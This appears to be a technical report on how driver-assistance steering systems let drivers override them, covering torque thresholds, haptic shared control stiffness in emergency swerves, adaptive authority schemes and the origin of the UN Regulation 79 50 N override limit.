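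The published rule can give the wrong answer when p is below that minimum. With p at 0.5 and a gap of 0.45, it recommends an agreed handover, which incurs a loss of 0.5 to avoid a loss of 0.45. Leaving the automation in control would result in a smaller loss, but the rule compares a handover only with an override.

The meaning of p also differs between the first paper and its companion, *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026). In the first, p is the likelihood that the human will use their authority to override. *Flip-Team* defines it as the chance that an attempted override succeeds, which depends on delays and the system's design. This second definition connects the model to the override threshold. In the worked steering example, p is about 0.96 at a threshold of 2.34 Nm and 0.89 at 3.18 Nm. At the higher threshold, the automation must be performing somewhat worse before an override is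 worth attempting.

The model alone cannot be used to calculate a threshold, because it does not include accidental inputs. If the designer could always raise p without any drawback, they would make every override succeed.

#### Has anyone tested the model on people?

Neither paper tested the model on people. In the first, Banik and Hovakimyan simulated a drone descending to a target height. They set the simulated human's probability of overriding at 0.3 early in the task, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 near the end. Over 1,000 simulated flights, their switching rule had an average penalty of 40.5, which was 6% lower than for the human alone (43.2) and 11% lower than for the automation alone (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which contradicts its results.

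A simpler rule, which gave the human control whenever the drone was too far from its target, had a cost of 55.3. That was worse than leaving either the human or the drone in control throughout, so a rule that reacts only to errors can waste effort on switching. The result depends on the paper's choice of costs and on a simulated human who behaves as the model assumes.

The companion paper simulated a car keeping to its lane at 15 metres per second. The switching rule reduced the worst-case cost by about 19% compared with automation alone, but by only about 1% compared with the human alone. In a separate, simpler simulation, Banik and Hovakimyan varied p from 0.1 to 0.9. Overriding became the best choice only when p reached about 0.68, and at 0.9 it was best in 32 of 40 time steps.

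In practice, a designer would have to estimate p. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest dividing the number of overrides by the number of opportunities to override. This ratio measures how often people intervene, but not how often their attempts succeed. To measure that, the system would also have to record attempts that stayed below the threshold.

### How real drivers differ from the formula

#### Costs and rates change with the situation

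The threshold formula treats every failed intervention as equally bad, but drivers intervene for many reasons. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) recorded an intervention every 1.7 minutes on average. In about a quarter of these, drivers changed speed on a straight road out of personal preference. The paper estimated that 66% of interventions would be unnecessary if the system had perfect input data and matched each driver's wishes.

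The threshold can depend heavily on which interventions are counted. The worked example assumed two deliberate inputs per 1,000 hours, which makes sense only for emergencies. If a driver instead makes one routine correction an hour, and ignoring it is about as bad as an accidental disengagement, these corrections alone would lower the best threshold to 1.2 Nm with the same torque distributions.

The need to steer also varies along the road. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) studied cars with lane-keeping assistance and found that a strong steering input followed 27% of the seconds in which the car reported a low-confidence lane detection, compared with 6% for high-confidence detections. The difference disappeared after controlling for how sharply the planned path turned. Drivers were responding to the road, so a system could use the planned path to predict when deliberate inputs are more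 likely. In the worked example, the threshold would fall to 1.8 Nm if deliberate inputs were four times as common.

The General Motors patent and the 2023 application both lower the threshold as the car goes faster, because steering then takes less torque. A third patent document, *Methods and Systems for a Unified Driver Override* (2023), sets the threshold for one side of the car according to the type of assistance in use when there is an external threat. Different thresholds for left and right can be reasonable, because an accidental pull towards a lorry in the next lane could do more harm than one towards an empty lane.

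#### People push harder when something resists

The formula treats an input below the threshold as a failure, but a person who feels resistance can push harder. In the box experiment, Marra and colleagues found that people pulled about 16% harder when the robot's arms did not yield (4.74 N) than when they did (4.07 N).

If drivers reacted the same way, the mean deliberate torque in the worked example would rise from 5 to about 5.8 Nm. At a threshold of 2.34 Nm, the system would miss 1% of deliberate inputs instead of 4%, and the best threshold would rise to 2.7 Nm. But the second, harder pull takes time, so some overrides counted as successes would come too late. A box is also a poor substitute for a steering wheel at motorway speed, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

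Steering assistance can also reduce the torque drivers apply. In *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control*, drivers applied less torque with steering guidance than when they steered alone, and the least when the guidance adapted to their muscle activity. A threshold based on torque measured during manual driving could therefore be too high for the same driver with assistance on.

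Urgency may also affect the strength of an input. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, drivers who reacted later tended to turn the wheel further. If the most urgent inputs are also the strongest, a threshold misses a smaller share of them than of all inputs. However, the study measured steering angle, and a larger angle does not always mean more torque.

#### Failed interventions are too rare to count easily

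At the calculated threshold of 2.34 Nm, the worked example produces about one failed intervention every 13,000 hours. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 4% of deliberate inputs, a tester would need to see it register 74 in a row. At two deliberate inputs per 1,000 hours, that would take about 37,000 hours of driving.

*Removable Defects* (2026) argued that the number of labelled fatal cases needed to train a sufficiently reliable detector grows in proportion to the severity of a miss. These cases are hard to collect, and nobody can deliberately create them on public roads.

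Simulators can stage emergencies but may still produce few overrides. In *Do you trust me?*, only two of 34 participants intervened when the car swerved or braked to avoid a hazard. Both used the brake, so the experiment could not measure the torque of a steering override.

Records from ordinary driving are larger but can be misleading. If a car logs only the inputs that disengaged its automation, pulls too gentle to disengage it are missing. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* found that steering activity peaks after disengagement. Much of the recorded steering therefore comes from a driver who is already in control, and is weak evidence of how hard the driver pulled to take over.

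The gentlest deliberate pulls matter most because the system is most likely to miss them. If the standard deviation of deliberate torque were 2 Nm instead of 1.5 Nm, a system with a threshold of 2.34 Nm would miss 9% of deliberate pulls instead of 4%. Ten recorded pulls would not be enough to reliably tell these two standard deviations apart, and collecting them would take 5,000 hours at the example's rate.

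## How firmly should automated steering resist the driver's hands?

In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor both apply torque to the same steering wheel, and the driver can feel what the motor is doing. The driver overrides the automation by pushing harder than the motor, so the system needs no override threshold. The designer must still decide how firmly the motor should push back.

### How haptic shared control works

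Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Shared Control Between Human and Machine*, described an early version for cars. Their controller had a map of the road. From the car's position and heading, it calculated the wheel angle that would bring the car back to the centre line. It then commanded a torque in proportion to the gap between that angle and the actual one:

motor torque = stiffness × (desired angle − actual angle)

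Stiffness is the main part of the automation's impedance, which is how strongly it resists being moved from its intended angle. It is measured in newton-metres per radian (Nm/rad), and a radian is about 57 degrees. When the wheel is at the intended angle, the motor applies no torque. If the driver turns the wheel away, the motor pulls it back like a spring, harder as the gap grows. Griffiths and Gillespie compared the feeling to front tyres rolling along ruts in the road.

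They limited the stiffness so that the driver could always override the controller. With infinite stiffness, the wheel would follow the automation whatever the driver did. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), a simulator system for teaching race driving, comes close to this at its highest assistance level, where the motor is meant to cancel the driver's torque completely.

The driver's arms behave like a spring too. Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, model them as one whose stiffness the driver can change. A driver who relaxes lets the motor turn the wheel, while one who grips harder and tenses opposing muscles holds it closer to where they want it. If the wheel is still, and ignoring the tyres' tendency to straighten it, it settles at a weighted average:

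wheel angle = (arm stiffness × driver's angle + motor stiffness × automation's angle) ÷ (arm stiffness + motor stiffness)

Suppose the automation's target is a wheel angle of 30 degrees to the left, and the driver wants to go straight, with an arm stiffness of 10 Nm/rad (an invented figure). The wheel settles at 11 degrees left if the motor's stiffness is 5.96 Nm/rad and at 19 degrees left if it is 18.46 Nm/rad. To hold the wheel straight, the driver would have to aim to the right of centre and apply 3.1 Nm against the softer motor or 9.7 Nm against the stiffer one. On a wheel with a 0.19 m radius, that is 16 N or 51 N at the rim. The second figure is just above the United Nations limit on the force needed to override driver assistance.

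Griffiths and Gillespie tested their controller on 11 people in a simulator. They put cylinders in the middle of the road and left them off the controller's map, so drivers had to push against the motor to steer round them. With the motor's help, drivers kept to the centre line at least 30% more accurately and needed to look at the road 29% less. But the simulated car moved at only 7 metres per second, and the researchers had chosen torques low enough that drivers would not object to overriding them, without measuring the extra effort this took.

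### A soft wheel and a stiff wheel in an emergency

Emergencies are a harder test because the driver has no time to work out what the motor is doing. In *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, 48 people drove a simulated car at a constant 60 km/h. Occasionally, a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle came out from the right and stopped in the lane about one second ahead. The automation, otherwise off, swerved left around the obstacle and back into the lane.

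The researchers divided the drivers into three groups of 16. One group had a soft wheel, with a motor stiffness of 5.96 Nm/rad, and another had a stiff wheel at 18.46 Nm/rad. For the third group, the simulator decoupled the steering wheel during the swerve. These drivers could feel the motor and turn the wheel, but their steering had no effect on the car.

The automation steered each driver around eight obstacles correctly, then failed without warning on the last run. For half of each group it did nothing when an obstacle appeared, and for the other half it swerved into oncoming traffic although the lane ahead was clear. The table gives the number of collisions.

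| What the automation did | Soft wheel | Stiff wheel | Decoupled wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered correctly | 29 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| Steered wrongly | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Stayed idle | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

When the automation was right, the stiff wheel reduced collisions from 23% to 5%. Startled drivers tend to fight a sudden swerve, and a stiff wheel was harder for them to disturb. When the automation was wrong, the stiff wheel raised collisions from three in eight to seven in eight. Both differences were statistically significant. Drivers with the stiff wheel said they recognised the wrong swerve but found it difficult to override in time. They did barely better than drivers whose steering was disconnected.

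The idle failure is harder to interpret. The motor applied no torque, so the soft and stiff wheels felt the same, and stiffness cannot directly explain why two drivers crashed with the soft wheel and four with the stiff one. After eight firm swerves, drivers with the stiff wheel may have learned to leave obstacles to the automation. Drivers in the decoupled group said they had relied on it, and they reacted late or not at all. But the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

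The stiff wheel had drawbacks even when the automation was right. Some drivers found it sudden and aggressive, and a few cars swung past the far edge of the road. The researchers suspect that these drivers resisted the motor at first and gave in once they saw the obstacle. That would fit the torque formula, because holding the wheel back widens the gap between the wheel's actual and desired angles, so the motor is already pulling hard when the driver lets go.

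No group steered without automation, so the experiment did not test whether the soft wheel was better than ordinary driving. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites an earlier experiment that made this comparison. With 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle, drivers hit it 15.2% of the time with haptic shared control and 21.2% of the time when steering alone.

### How often can the automation be wrong before a soft wheel is better?

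The collision counts give a rough answer. Let w be the share of interventions in which the automation steers wrongly. The expected collision rates are:

soft wheel = (1 − w) × 29/128 + w × 3/8

stiff wheel = (1 − w) × 6/128 + w × 7/8

The stiff wheel is better if the collisions it prevents in correct swerves outnumber those it adds in wrong ones:

(1 − w) × 23/128 > w × 4/8

Solving this gives w < 0.264, so on these figures the stiff wheel leads to fewer collisions if the steering is wrong in less than about 26% of interventions.

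| Share of interventions that are wrong | Collisions per 100 interventions, soft wheel | Collisions per 100 interventions, stiff wheel |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22.8 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 24.1 | 13.0 |
| 26.4% | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| 50% | 30.1 | 46.1 |

Real emergencies are so rare that even occasional false alarms can make up a quarter or more of a system's interventions. If a car needed an emergency swerve once in 50,000 hours and swerved for no reason once in 100,000 hours, a third of its interventions would be wrong. The soft wheel would then be the better choice, even though the automation almost never makes a mistake.

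The calculation treats all collisions as equally harmful. A wrong swerve into oncoming traffic could do more harm than hitting a stationary car, though perhaps not more than hitting a pedestrian. If a collision after a wrong swerve were five times as harmful as one after a correct swerve, the break-even point would fall to about 7%.

The break-even point of 26% also relies on only eight wrong swerves per group. It would be 32% if one more driver with the soft wheel had crashed, and 22% if one fewer had. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about 3 to 76 percentage points, which would put the break-even point anywhere from 19% to 86%. The 128 correct swerves are a larger sample, but they come from 16 drivers who each met eight obstacles, so they are not independent results.

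By the same calculation, the decoupled wheel does best as long as fewer than about 27% of interventions are wrong, but it would leave the driver unable to correct a wrong swerve.

The drivers' expectations could also have affected the result. The researchers told them that the automation would always help, and it helped eight times before it failed. A driver who had already experienced a false swerve might be quicker to resist the next one, but also more likely to fight a correct swerve.

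### Is sharing torque better than switching control?

A designer could avoid choosing a stiffness by giving the driver a switch. In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) compared haptic shared control with two arrangements in which control changes hands all at once. In one, the automation steered until the driver pressed a button on the wheel. In the other, the driver steered until the automation detected a likely collision and took over with a stiffer motor.

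Eleven people drove a simulator at 36 km/h past ten obstacles per run. The drivers could not see two of the obstacles, and the automation did not detect another two. The table shows how many obstacles the drivers hit.

| Who could detect the obstacle | Shared torque | Driver presses a button | Automation takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 of 198 | 5 of 198 | 3 of 198 |
| Only the automation | 3 of 66 | 4 of 66 | 19 of 66 |
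| Only the driver | 2 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 0 of 66 |

The 19 collisions happened mainly because drivers would not let go of the wheel when the automation tried to steer round something they couldn't see. The arrangement made a statistically significant difference to collisions only for this kind of obstacle. When only the driver could see the obstacle, the button prevented collisions as well as shared torque did, but drivers using it started to steer later (8.3 m before the obstacle, compared with 9.7 m) and swung wider. They needed time to realise that the automation had missed the obstacle and then to press the button.

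The paper concludes that haptic shared control gave the best overall performance. The evidence is stronger for smooth steering than for safety, because the overall difference in collisions was not statistically significant. The drivers also knew that the automation would miss two obstacles in every ten, so they were probably more alert than someone whose car fails once a year. Even so, sharing control introduced some mistakes, since neither the driver nor the automation hit any obstacle they could detect when steering alone.

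A newer experiment used a very low torque threshold instead of a button. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people overtake slower traffic at 50 km/h in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. On every automated run, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In one mode, the driver and motor shared torque throughout. In the other, the driver took full control by applying more than 0.2 Nm, and the motor gradually resumed steering after the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second.

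When drivers shared torque with the motor, they reacted sooner, used less peak torque and kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist. A lack of strength cannot explain the slower reactions in the threshold mode, since 0.2 Nm is about 1 N at the rim of an ordinary wheel. The researchers used different signals to detect a reaction in each mode, which may account for some of the difference. But one driver described being physically disengaged from the steering in the threshold mode, and four mentioned the effort of readjusting after abrupt takeovers. Drivers can be slow to start steering even when the threshold is low enough for anyone to cross.

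#### A pedal that pushes back

The same idea works for speed. In *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams*, Koerten, Abbink and Zgonnikov (2022) built an accelerator pedal that became stiffer when the driver pressed it further than the automation recommended, and slightly softer when the driver should speed up. They wanted to smooth out the stop-and-go waves that form in dense traffic without any obvious cause.

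One study compared a haptic pedal with manual driving and with full automation of speed, using 24 drivers on a simulated ring road. A traffic jam remained at the end of the session for nine drivers under manual control, two with the haptic pedal and none under full automation. After eight minutes, the system stopped detecting the car in front. Five of the 24 drivers then crashed under full automation, and none did with the haptic pedal. The difference in crashes was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), but drivers kept a significantly larger gap to the car in front with the haptic pedal.

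As with the steering wheel, the arrangement that gave the automation more authority worked better until the automation failed. When full automation failed, the system pressed the accelerator itself, whereas the faulty haptic pedal only became easier to press, and the car did not speed up unless the driver pressed it. We can learn little from this result about how stiff a pedal should be, but it shows the value of a design in which a fault changes the resistance a driver feels without moving the control.

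The researchers wanted to add the same feedback to the brake but dropped the idea because people in pilot tests felt unsafe when the pedal was stiffer or softer than they expected.

### Changing the stiffness while driving

A motor does not have to keep the same stiffness all the time. It could be soft when the car is well within its lane and stiff when the car is about to leave it. Zwaan (2018), in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, tried this with 14 drivers in a Delft simulator. The stiffness depended on the time to lane crossing, which is how long the car would take to leave its lane if it continued on its present course. With more than two seconds left, the wheel was at its softest. Below two seconds, the stiffness rose smoothly:

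stiffness = minimum + added stiffness × (1 + cos(π × (t + 2)/4))

Here t is the time to lane crossing in seconds. In the experiment, the minimum stiffness was 0.49 Nm/rad, and up to 0.97 Nm/rad was added to it. The stiffness was therefore about 0.77 Nm/rad one second from the edge of the lane and reached its maximum of 1.46 Nm/rad at the edge. It went no higher outside the lane, because the driver might have a good reason to be there.

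Even this maximum was only a quarter as stiff as the soft setting in the emergency steering experiment. Zwaan chose it as the stiffest setting that people in a pilot test would accept for ordinary lane keeping. A stiffness that feels intrusive on a bend may be far too low to stop a startled driver from disturbing an emergency swerve.

With the adaptive wheel, drivers and the motor opposed each other with less torque than when the wheel was always stiff. In wide bends, drivers steered against the always-stiff wheel 30% of the time and against the others 11% of the time. The adaptive wheel also needed fewer steering corrections on narrow roads than a wheel that was always soft. But drivers did not report a lower workload with the adaptive wheel or clearly prefer it.

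The experiment does not show that adaptive stiffness gives drivers the safety of a stiff wheel with the comfort of a soft one. The constantly stiff wheel did not improve safety margins over the constantly soft one, so there was no safety benefit to preserve. On wide roads, the adaptive wheel's average stiffness was within about 3% of its minimum, which helps explain why it caused so little conflict. The automation also never made a mistake that the driver had to correct.

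Such a mistake could expose a weakness in the rule. A driver who pulls out quickly to avoid a cyclist is about to cross the edge of the lane, so the wheel becomes stiffer just as the driver needs to override it. Zwaan also tested a version that stiffened the wheel only towards the nearer edge, so that drivers could easily steer back to safety. That version would not help this driver, who is steering towards that edge on purpose. In the experiment, the two versions produced nearly the same stiffness and no detectable difference in conflict.

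*Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority* (Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2019) describes a similar problem with an earlier design, which stiffened the wheel as the car moved away from the centre of its lane. This increased the torque conflict with drivers who were content to drive slightly off centre. Another design gave no help in the middle of the lane and switched on near the edges, which led drivers to weave around the switching point. Drivers found this second design hard to predict, so Zwaan and colleagues used a smooth curve.

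#### Who should gain authority in a disagreement?

Other designs adjust authority based on what the driver does, but they can respond to the same disagreement in opposite ways. *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) multiplies the driver's steering input by the automation's and sums the result over a short period. The total is negative when the two have mostly steered in opposite directions, which gives the driver more authority, while steering the same way gives the automation more.

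That would help a driver stop a wrong swerve. It would also give more authority to a startled driver fighting a correct one, which seems to be how most of the collisions with the soft wheel happened. Izadi and Ghasemi allow for the opposite response. Their simulated motor softens when the automation is meant to hand over control, but stiffens when the driver's steering is not enough to avoid an obstacle. This works if the automation has detected the obstacle correctly, but if there is no obstacle, the driver has to fight a motor that is getting stiffer.

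*Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025) bases the automation's share of control on two scores between 0 and 1, one for how aware the driver seems to be of a possible collision and one for how able they are to avoid it:

automation's share = the larger of a fixed minimum and (1 − awareness) × (1 − ability)

If both scores are 0.5, the automation's share is 0.25. If both are 0.9, the formula gives 0.01, but the minimum share may be higher. The minimum keeps the automation involved even when the driver is judged fully capable, so the driver can never remove its influence completely, including when the automation is wrong.

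Mixing the driver's and the automation's inputs differs from having both apply torque to the same wheel. Koerten and colleagues point out that if a system averages the two braking inputs, a driver who brakes hard while the automation does nothing gets only half the braking they asked for. With haptic shared control, the position of the pedal or wheel decides what the car does, so a driver who pushes hard enough gets all the braking or steering they asked for.

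Authority can also shift gradually during a planned handover. In *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025), the weight on the driver's goals rises as the weight on the assistance system's goals falls. The feel of the wheel therefore doesn't change suddenly, but a driver who needs to swerve partway through the handover would still have to push against some of the assistance.

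### Following the path the driver would choose

Much of the conflict between driver and automation in ordinary driving arises because they take bends differently, not because of any danger. In Zwaan's experiment, the automation cut corners more sharply than most drivers did. Some drivers disliked its path and rated stiffer settings lower, while others were comfortable with it and rated them higher.

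Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018), in *A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts*, tackled this with a controller that lets designers adjust several things separately:

- the path that the automation tries to follow
- how much of the steering for that path the motor supplies in advance
- how strongly it corrects the car when it strays from the path
- how stiff the wheel is

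The new controller starts turning the wheel as the car enters a bend, following a path based on how people drive, whereas an older controller waits for the car to stray and then corrects it. In a simulator, conflicts between driver and controller were 2.3 times less frequent than with the team's previous controller, and drivers used 3.2 times less torque. The researchers attributed the improvement mainly to steering in advance and to a path that suited the way drivers enter curves.

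In *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering*, Huijsing, Pool and colleagues (2026) increased the amount of steering supplied in advance until the motor provided all of it. Torque conflict fell by 70% and steering effort by 81%. The car stayed closer to its intended path, and drivers liked the system more as the support increased.

This suggests that a motor can do most of the steering without being hard to override. Zwaan's simulations help explain why. Changing the stiffness affected the wheel angle and torque only when the driver and the automation wanted different angles. A designer could therefore combine a high level of support with low stiffness, so that the motor does nearly all the steering in a bend but gives way easily when the driver disagrees.

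A driver with so little to do may stop paying attention. Neither Delft experiment on these controllers reported how drivers coped when the automation followed a dangerous path.

#### When the path is too slow

Even a sensible path can be wrong for the situation. *Highly Automated Driving* (van Dintel, 2019) studied what happens when a driver takes over from automated driving to avoid a stationary car. Thirty people aged 22 to 62 played a game on a touchscreen until the system asked them to take over, five or seven seconds before they would reach the car. When they intervened, the automation either switched off completely or kept guiding them through the lane change with torque on the wheel, depending on the condition.

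The guidance made drivers' paths more consistent and reduced their sideways acceleration. There were five collisions in 600 takeovers, four of them without guidance. But guided drivers passed closer to the stationary car and resisted the motor more when they had only five seconds.

The motor always guided the car through a four-second lane change. When drivers had five seconds available, they took about two to react, which left three for the lane change. The guidance prevented oversteering in some other takeovers. Here it steered in the right direction but too slowly, so a driver who wanted to turn more sharply had to push against it.

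### Drivers' strength and tests on real roads

A suitable motor stiffness depends on the driver. In the earlier example, halving the driver's arm stiffness from 10 to 5 Nm/rad would increase the unwanted turn from 11 to 16 degrees with the soft motor, and from 19 to 24 degrees with the stiff one. The weaker driver would still have a smaller unwanted turn with the soft motor than the stronger driver would with the stiff one. Choosing a softer motor can therefore make it much easier for older or weaker drivers to override the automation.

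The experiments mostly tested young adults. Everyone in the emergency steering experiment was between 20 and 30, and the drivers in George and colleagues' study were between 23 and 36. If older drivers take longer to overpower a stiff wheel, the break-even point of 26% is too high for them. If they also disturb a correct swerve less when startled, the stiff wheel helps them less, because it helped by limiting that disturbance.

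A stiff wheel could also hurt people. The emergency steering paper warns that unexpected wheel movement may injure the driver's hands, although the experiment did not study injuries. The motor in *Who's the Boss?* could produce up to 66 Nm, or about 350 N at the rim of its 38 cm wheel. Normal operation would need far less, but software that commands torque in proportion to the gap between the desired and actual steering angles could approach such a limit if a fault made the desired angle jump.

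Designers can prevent this by capping the motor's torque. With a cap of 9.5 Nm, for example, the stiff motor would stop pulling harder once the gap reached about 30 degrees, while the soft one would not reach the cap until 91 degrees. The driver would never have to overcome more than 9.5 Nm, however wrong the automation was. But a startled driver could also overpower a correct swerve more easily.

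Simulators leave out much of what a driver feels on the road. Roozendaal, in *Design and real-world evaluation of three types of haptic lane-keeping support systems*, tested three designs with truck drivers outside the simulator. He argues that researchers often evaluate lane-keeping systems in simulators and use different methods, which makes it unclear how a design choice will affect steering and acceptance in real driving. Simulator results probably differ most from real driving in emergencies, because a driver in a fixed simulator does not feel the car lurch and knows that hitting a simulated pedestrian will not hurt anyone.

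### Does predicting the driver's intent remove the trade-off?

Most everyday conflicts would disappear if the automation could predict exactly where the driver wanted to go. Researchers are working on several ways to do this. *MPC-Based Haptic Shared Steering System* builds a model of the driver's thinking and muscle response into the controller, so that it can choose its torque based on how the driver is likely to react. *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides* (2026) uses the driver's past overrides. Cruise control often accelerates too gently for a driver who is overtaking, so the driver presses the accelerator. The system learns from these overrides to predict how quickly that driver will want to accelerate next time.

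Drivers may feel understood even without such predictions. In George and colleagues' experiment, drivers were more likely to say that the car understood their intentions when there was less torque conflict, even though the automation was following a fixed, recorded path and could not adapt to them.

Predicting the driver's intent is less useful when the driver sees something different from what the automation detects. In *Who's the Boss?*, drivers held on to the wheel because they couldn't see the obstacle that the automation was avoiding. A perfect prediction would have shown that they intended to go straight on, but following that intention would have caused a collision. When the automation swerves for an obstacle that isn't there, the driver also intends to go straight on, and the automation should let them. The driver's intent is the same in both cases, so predicting it can't show whether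 the automation should yield.

Information about the automation's own reliability is therefore more useful here. The emergency steering paper suggests making the wheel stiff when the automation is confident and soft when it is not. The collision rates from that experiment can show how much this might help.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of every 100 interventions are wrong, and that the automation reports low confidence in 8 of those 10 and in 9 of the 90 correct ones. Of the 17 low-confidence interventions, 47% are wrong, which is above the break-even point, so a soft wheel is better for them. A stiff wheel is better for the other 83, of which only 2.4% are wrong.

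| Choice of wheel | Collisions per 100 interventions |
|---|---|
| Always soft | 24.1 |
| Always stiff | 13.0 |
| Soft when confidence is low, stiff otherwise | 10.6 |
| Soft for every wrong intervention, stiff for every correct one | 8.0 |

Switching the wheel's stiffness according to the automation's confidence prevents more collisions than either fixed setting, but the driver still faces a stiff wheel in two of the ten wrong swerves. If the automation could detect all its own mistakes, it would not make those wrong swerves. Without that ability, the designer still has to choose how firmly the wheel should resist when the automation's confidence is high and the driver disagrees.

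The example also assumes that drivers would handle a wheel of changing stiffness as well as the experiment's drivers handled one of constant stiffness. They might not, because they could not know in advance how hard to pull.

Making conflicts between the driver and the steering system rarer could make the remaining ones harder to handle. Drivers who regularly push against the motor learn how much force it takes to override it. A driver who has gone a year without a conflict may first learn this when the system swerves wrongly, with about a second to respond.

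## What do international steering rules require?

Carmakers have to choose an override force that regulators will accept. Countries that have joined the United Nations' 1958 agreement on vehicle rules choose which of its regulations to apply. If a country applies a regulation, it must accept vehicles that other countries have approved under that regulation.

Four regulations matter here. Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including functions that steer while the driver stays in charge. Regulation 171 covers driver assistance that controls both steering and speed. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways, and Regulation 185 covers automated driving systems more generally.

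### A maximum of 50 newtons

Some countries copy the UN text into their own law. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (2018) reprints Regulation 79 as an appendix. Under that text, a driver must be able to override steering assistance at any time "by deliberate action". Overriding it must take no more than 50 N of force, whether the system is briefly correcting the steering or continuously keeping the car in its lane.

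The same regulation limits the force needed to steer without any automation. In the test for cars, the driver has four seconds to turn from straight ahead into a tight circle at 10 km/h.

| Vehicle | Normal steering | Steering with a fault | Overriding lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 150 N | 300 N | 50 N |
| Light van | 200 N | 300 N | 50 N |
| Heavy lorry | 200 N | 450 N (500 N for some) | 50 N |

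A driver should therefore never need more than a third of the steering effort permitted for parking to override a car's lane keeping. The limit is set as a force at the rim, in newtons, so a larger wheel allows more torque. It comes to 12.5 Nm on a lorry's wheel with a radius of 0.25 m, compared with 9.5 Nm on the car's wheel in the earlier example.

The cap leaves designers a wide choice. In the earlier worked example, which uses invented torque figures, the best threshold for an attentive driver was 2.34 Nm, or about 12 N at the rim. A threshold of 50 N would also be legal, but only about one deliberate pull in 740 would reach it on the first attempt. Regulation 79 sets no minimum force, so a designer could also set the threshold at 1 N, and about 97% of accidental knocks would then override the system.

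#### How inspectors measure the force

To test corrective steering, a driver lets the car start to leave its lane until the system intervenes, then steers against the correction. To test lane keeping, the driver lets the car steer itself round a bend, then applies enough force to leave the lane. Inspectors record the force in both tests.

The lane-keeping bend is a gentle one. It has to produce 80 to 90% of the lowest cornering ability that the regulation accepts, which for a car travelling between 100 and 130 km/h is a sideways acceleration of 0.8 m/s². The radius follows from:

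bend radius = speed² ÷ sideways acceleration

At 120 km/h, this gives a radius of about 1.5 to 1.7 km. Some systems can corner much harder, at up to 3 m/s². To check that such a system stays in its lane, inspectors would use a bend with a radius of 410 to 460 m at the same speed, but they don't have to measure the override force there. The motor may apply more torque in the tighter bend, so the driver may have more to overcome. Manufacturers must provide documents showing that the force stays under 50 N throughout the system's operating range.

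When inspectors measure normal steering effort, they ignore any force that lasts less than 0.2 seconds. If they did the same in the override test, a system could pass even if it resisted with more than 50 N for almost 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about 7 m.

These tests don't include bumping the wheel to see whether the assistance stays on, so a car could pass them all even if its assistance switched off whenever the driver's knee touched the wheel.

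### Where the 50 N limit came from

In 2016 a UN working group was drafting new rules for automatically commanded steering functions (ACSF). One draft required designers to suppress "excessive intervention" by the steering, such as excessive torque, but did not define "excessive." In late June, OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, asked for measurable limits in its *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016).

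Three days earlier, OICA and CLEPA, which represents car parts suppliers, had submitted their own amendments to the lane-keeping rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatically Commanded Steering Functions*, an online register of the group's papers. TRL, a British transport research organisation, reviewed the drafts that December in its *Study on the assessment and certification of automated vehicles* (2016) and found that the industry text included a sentence setting a maximum override effort. The working group had discussed possible values at its seventh meeting, but the meeting report left that sentence out.

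TRL wanted the sentence restored. It recommended a limit "considerably lower than those for failing steering equipment", and for several of the functions it added that all drivers should be able to override them easily. A cap of 50 N is considerably lower, at a sixth of the limit for a car with faulty steering. Whether all drivers could easily override the functions at 50 N depends on how strong they are, but TRL provided no measurements of drivers' strength and proposed no specific limit.

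#### The bench study came after the rule

In August 2017, OICA and CLEPA gave the working group the *OICA-CLEPA bench study*, in which people tried a steering force of 50 N on a test bench. According to its summary, every participant agreed that the force was easy to handle. The two associations concluded that it was suitable for all the kinds of automatic steering under discussion, including emergency steering.

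This bench study came too late to be the source of the 50 N limit. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group had agreed a draft in November 2016 for a UN vote the following March. The version of Regulation 79 containing the limit came into force on 10 October 2017. Countries have six months to object to an amendment, so the text must have been final by about April. The study is dated 29 August on GlobalAutoRegs. It could have influenced later decisions to apply the limit to more functions.

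It is also weak evidence because the public summary doesn't give the number of participants or their age, sex or strength. Even if 10 randomly chosen drivers all found a force easy, up to 26% of all drivers could still struggle with it, at 95% confidence. With 30 drivers, that upper limit falls to 9.5%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. If the participants were engineers from the companies involved, even a large group might not represent older or weaker drivers.

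A bench test also leaves out most of what makes an override difficult. TRL's review describes a European code of practice for driver assistance, in which controllability depends on the driver noticing that the situation is critical, deciding what to do, and doing it quickly and accurately enough. Someone on a test bench who already knows they are about to push a wheel doesn't have to do the first two. The code suggests a test with ordinary drivers as one way to prove controllability.

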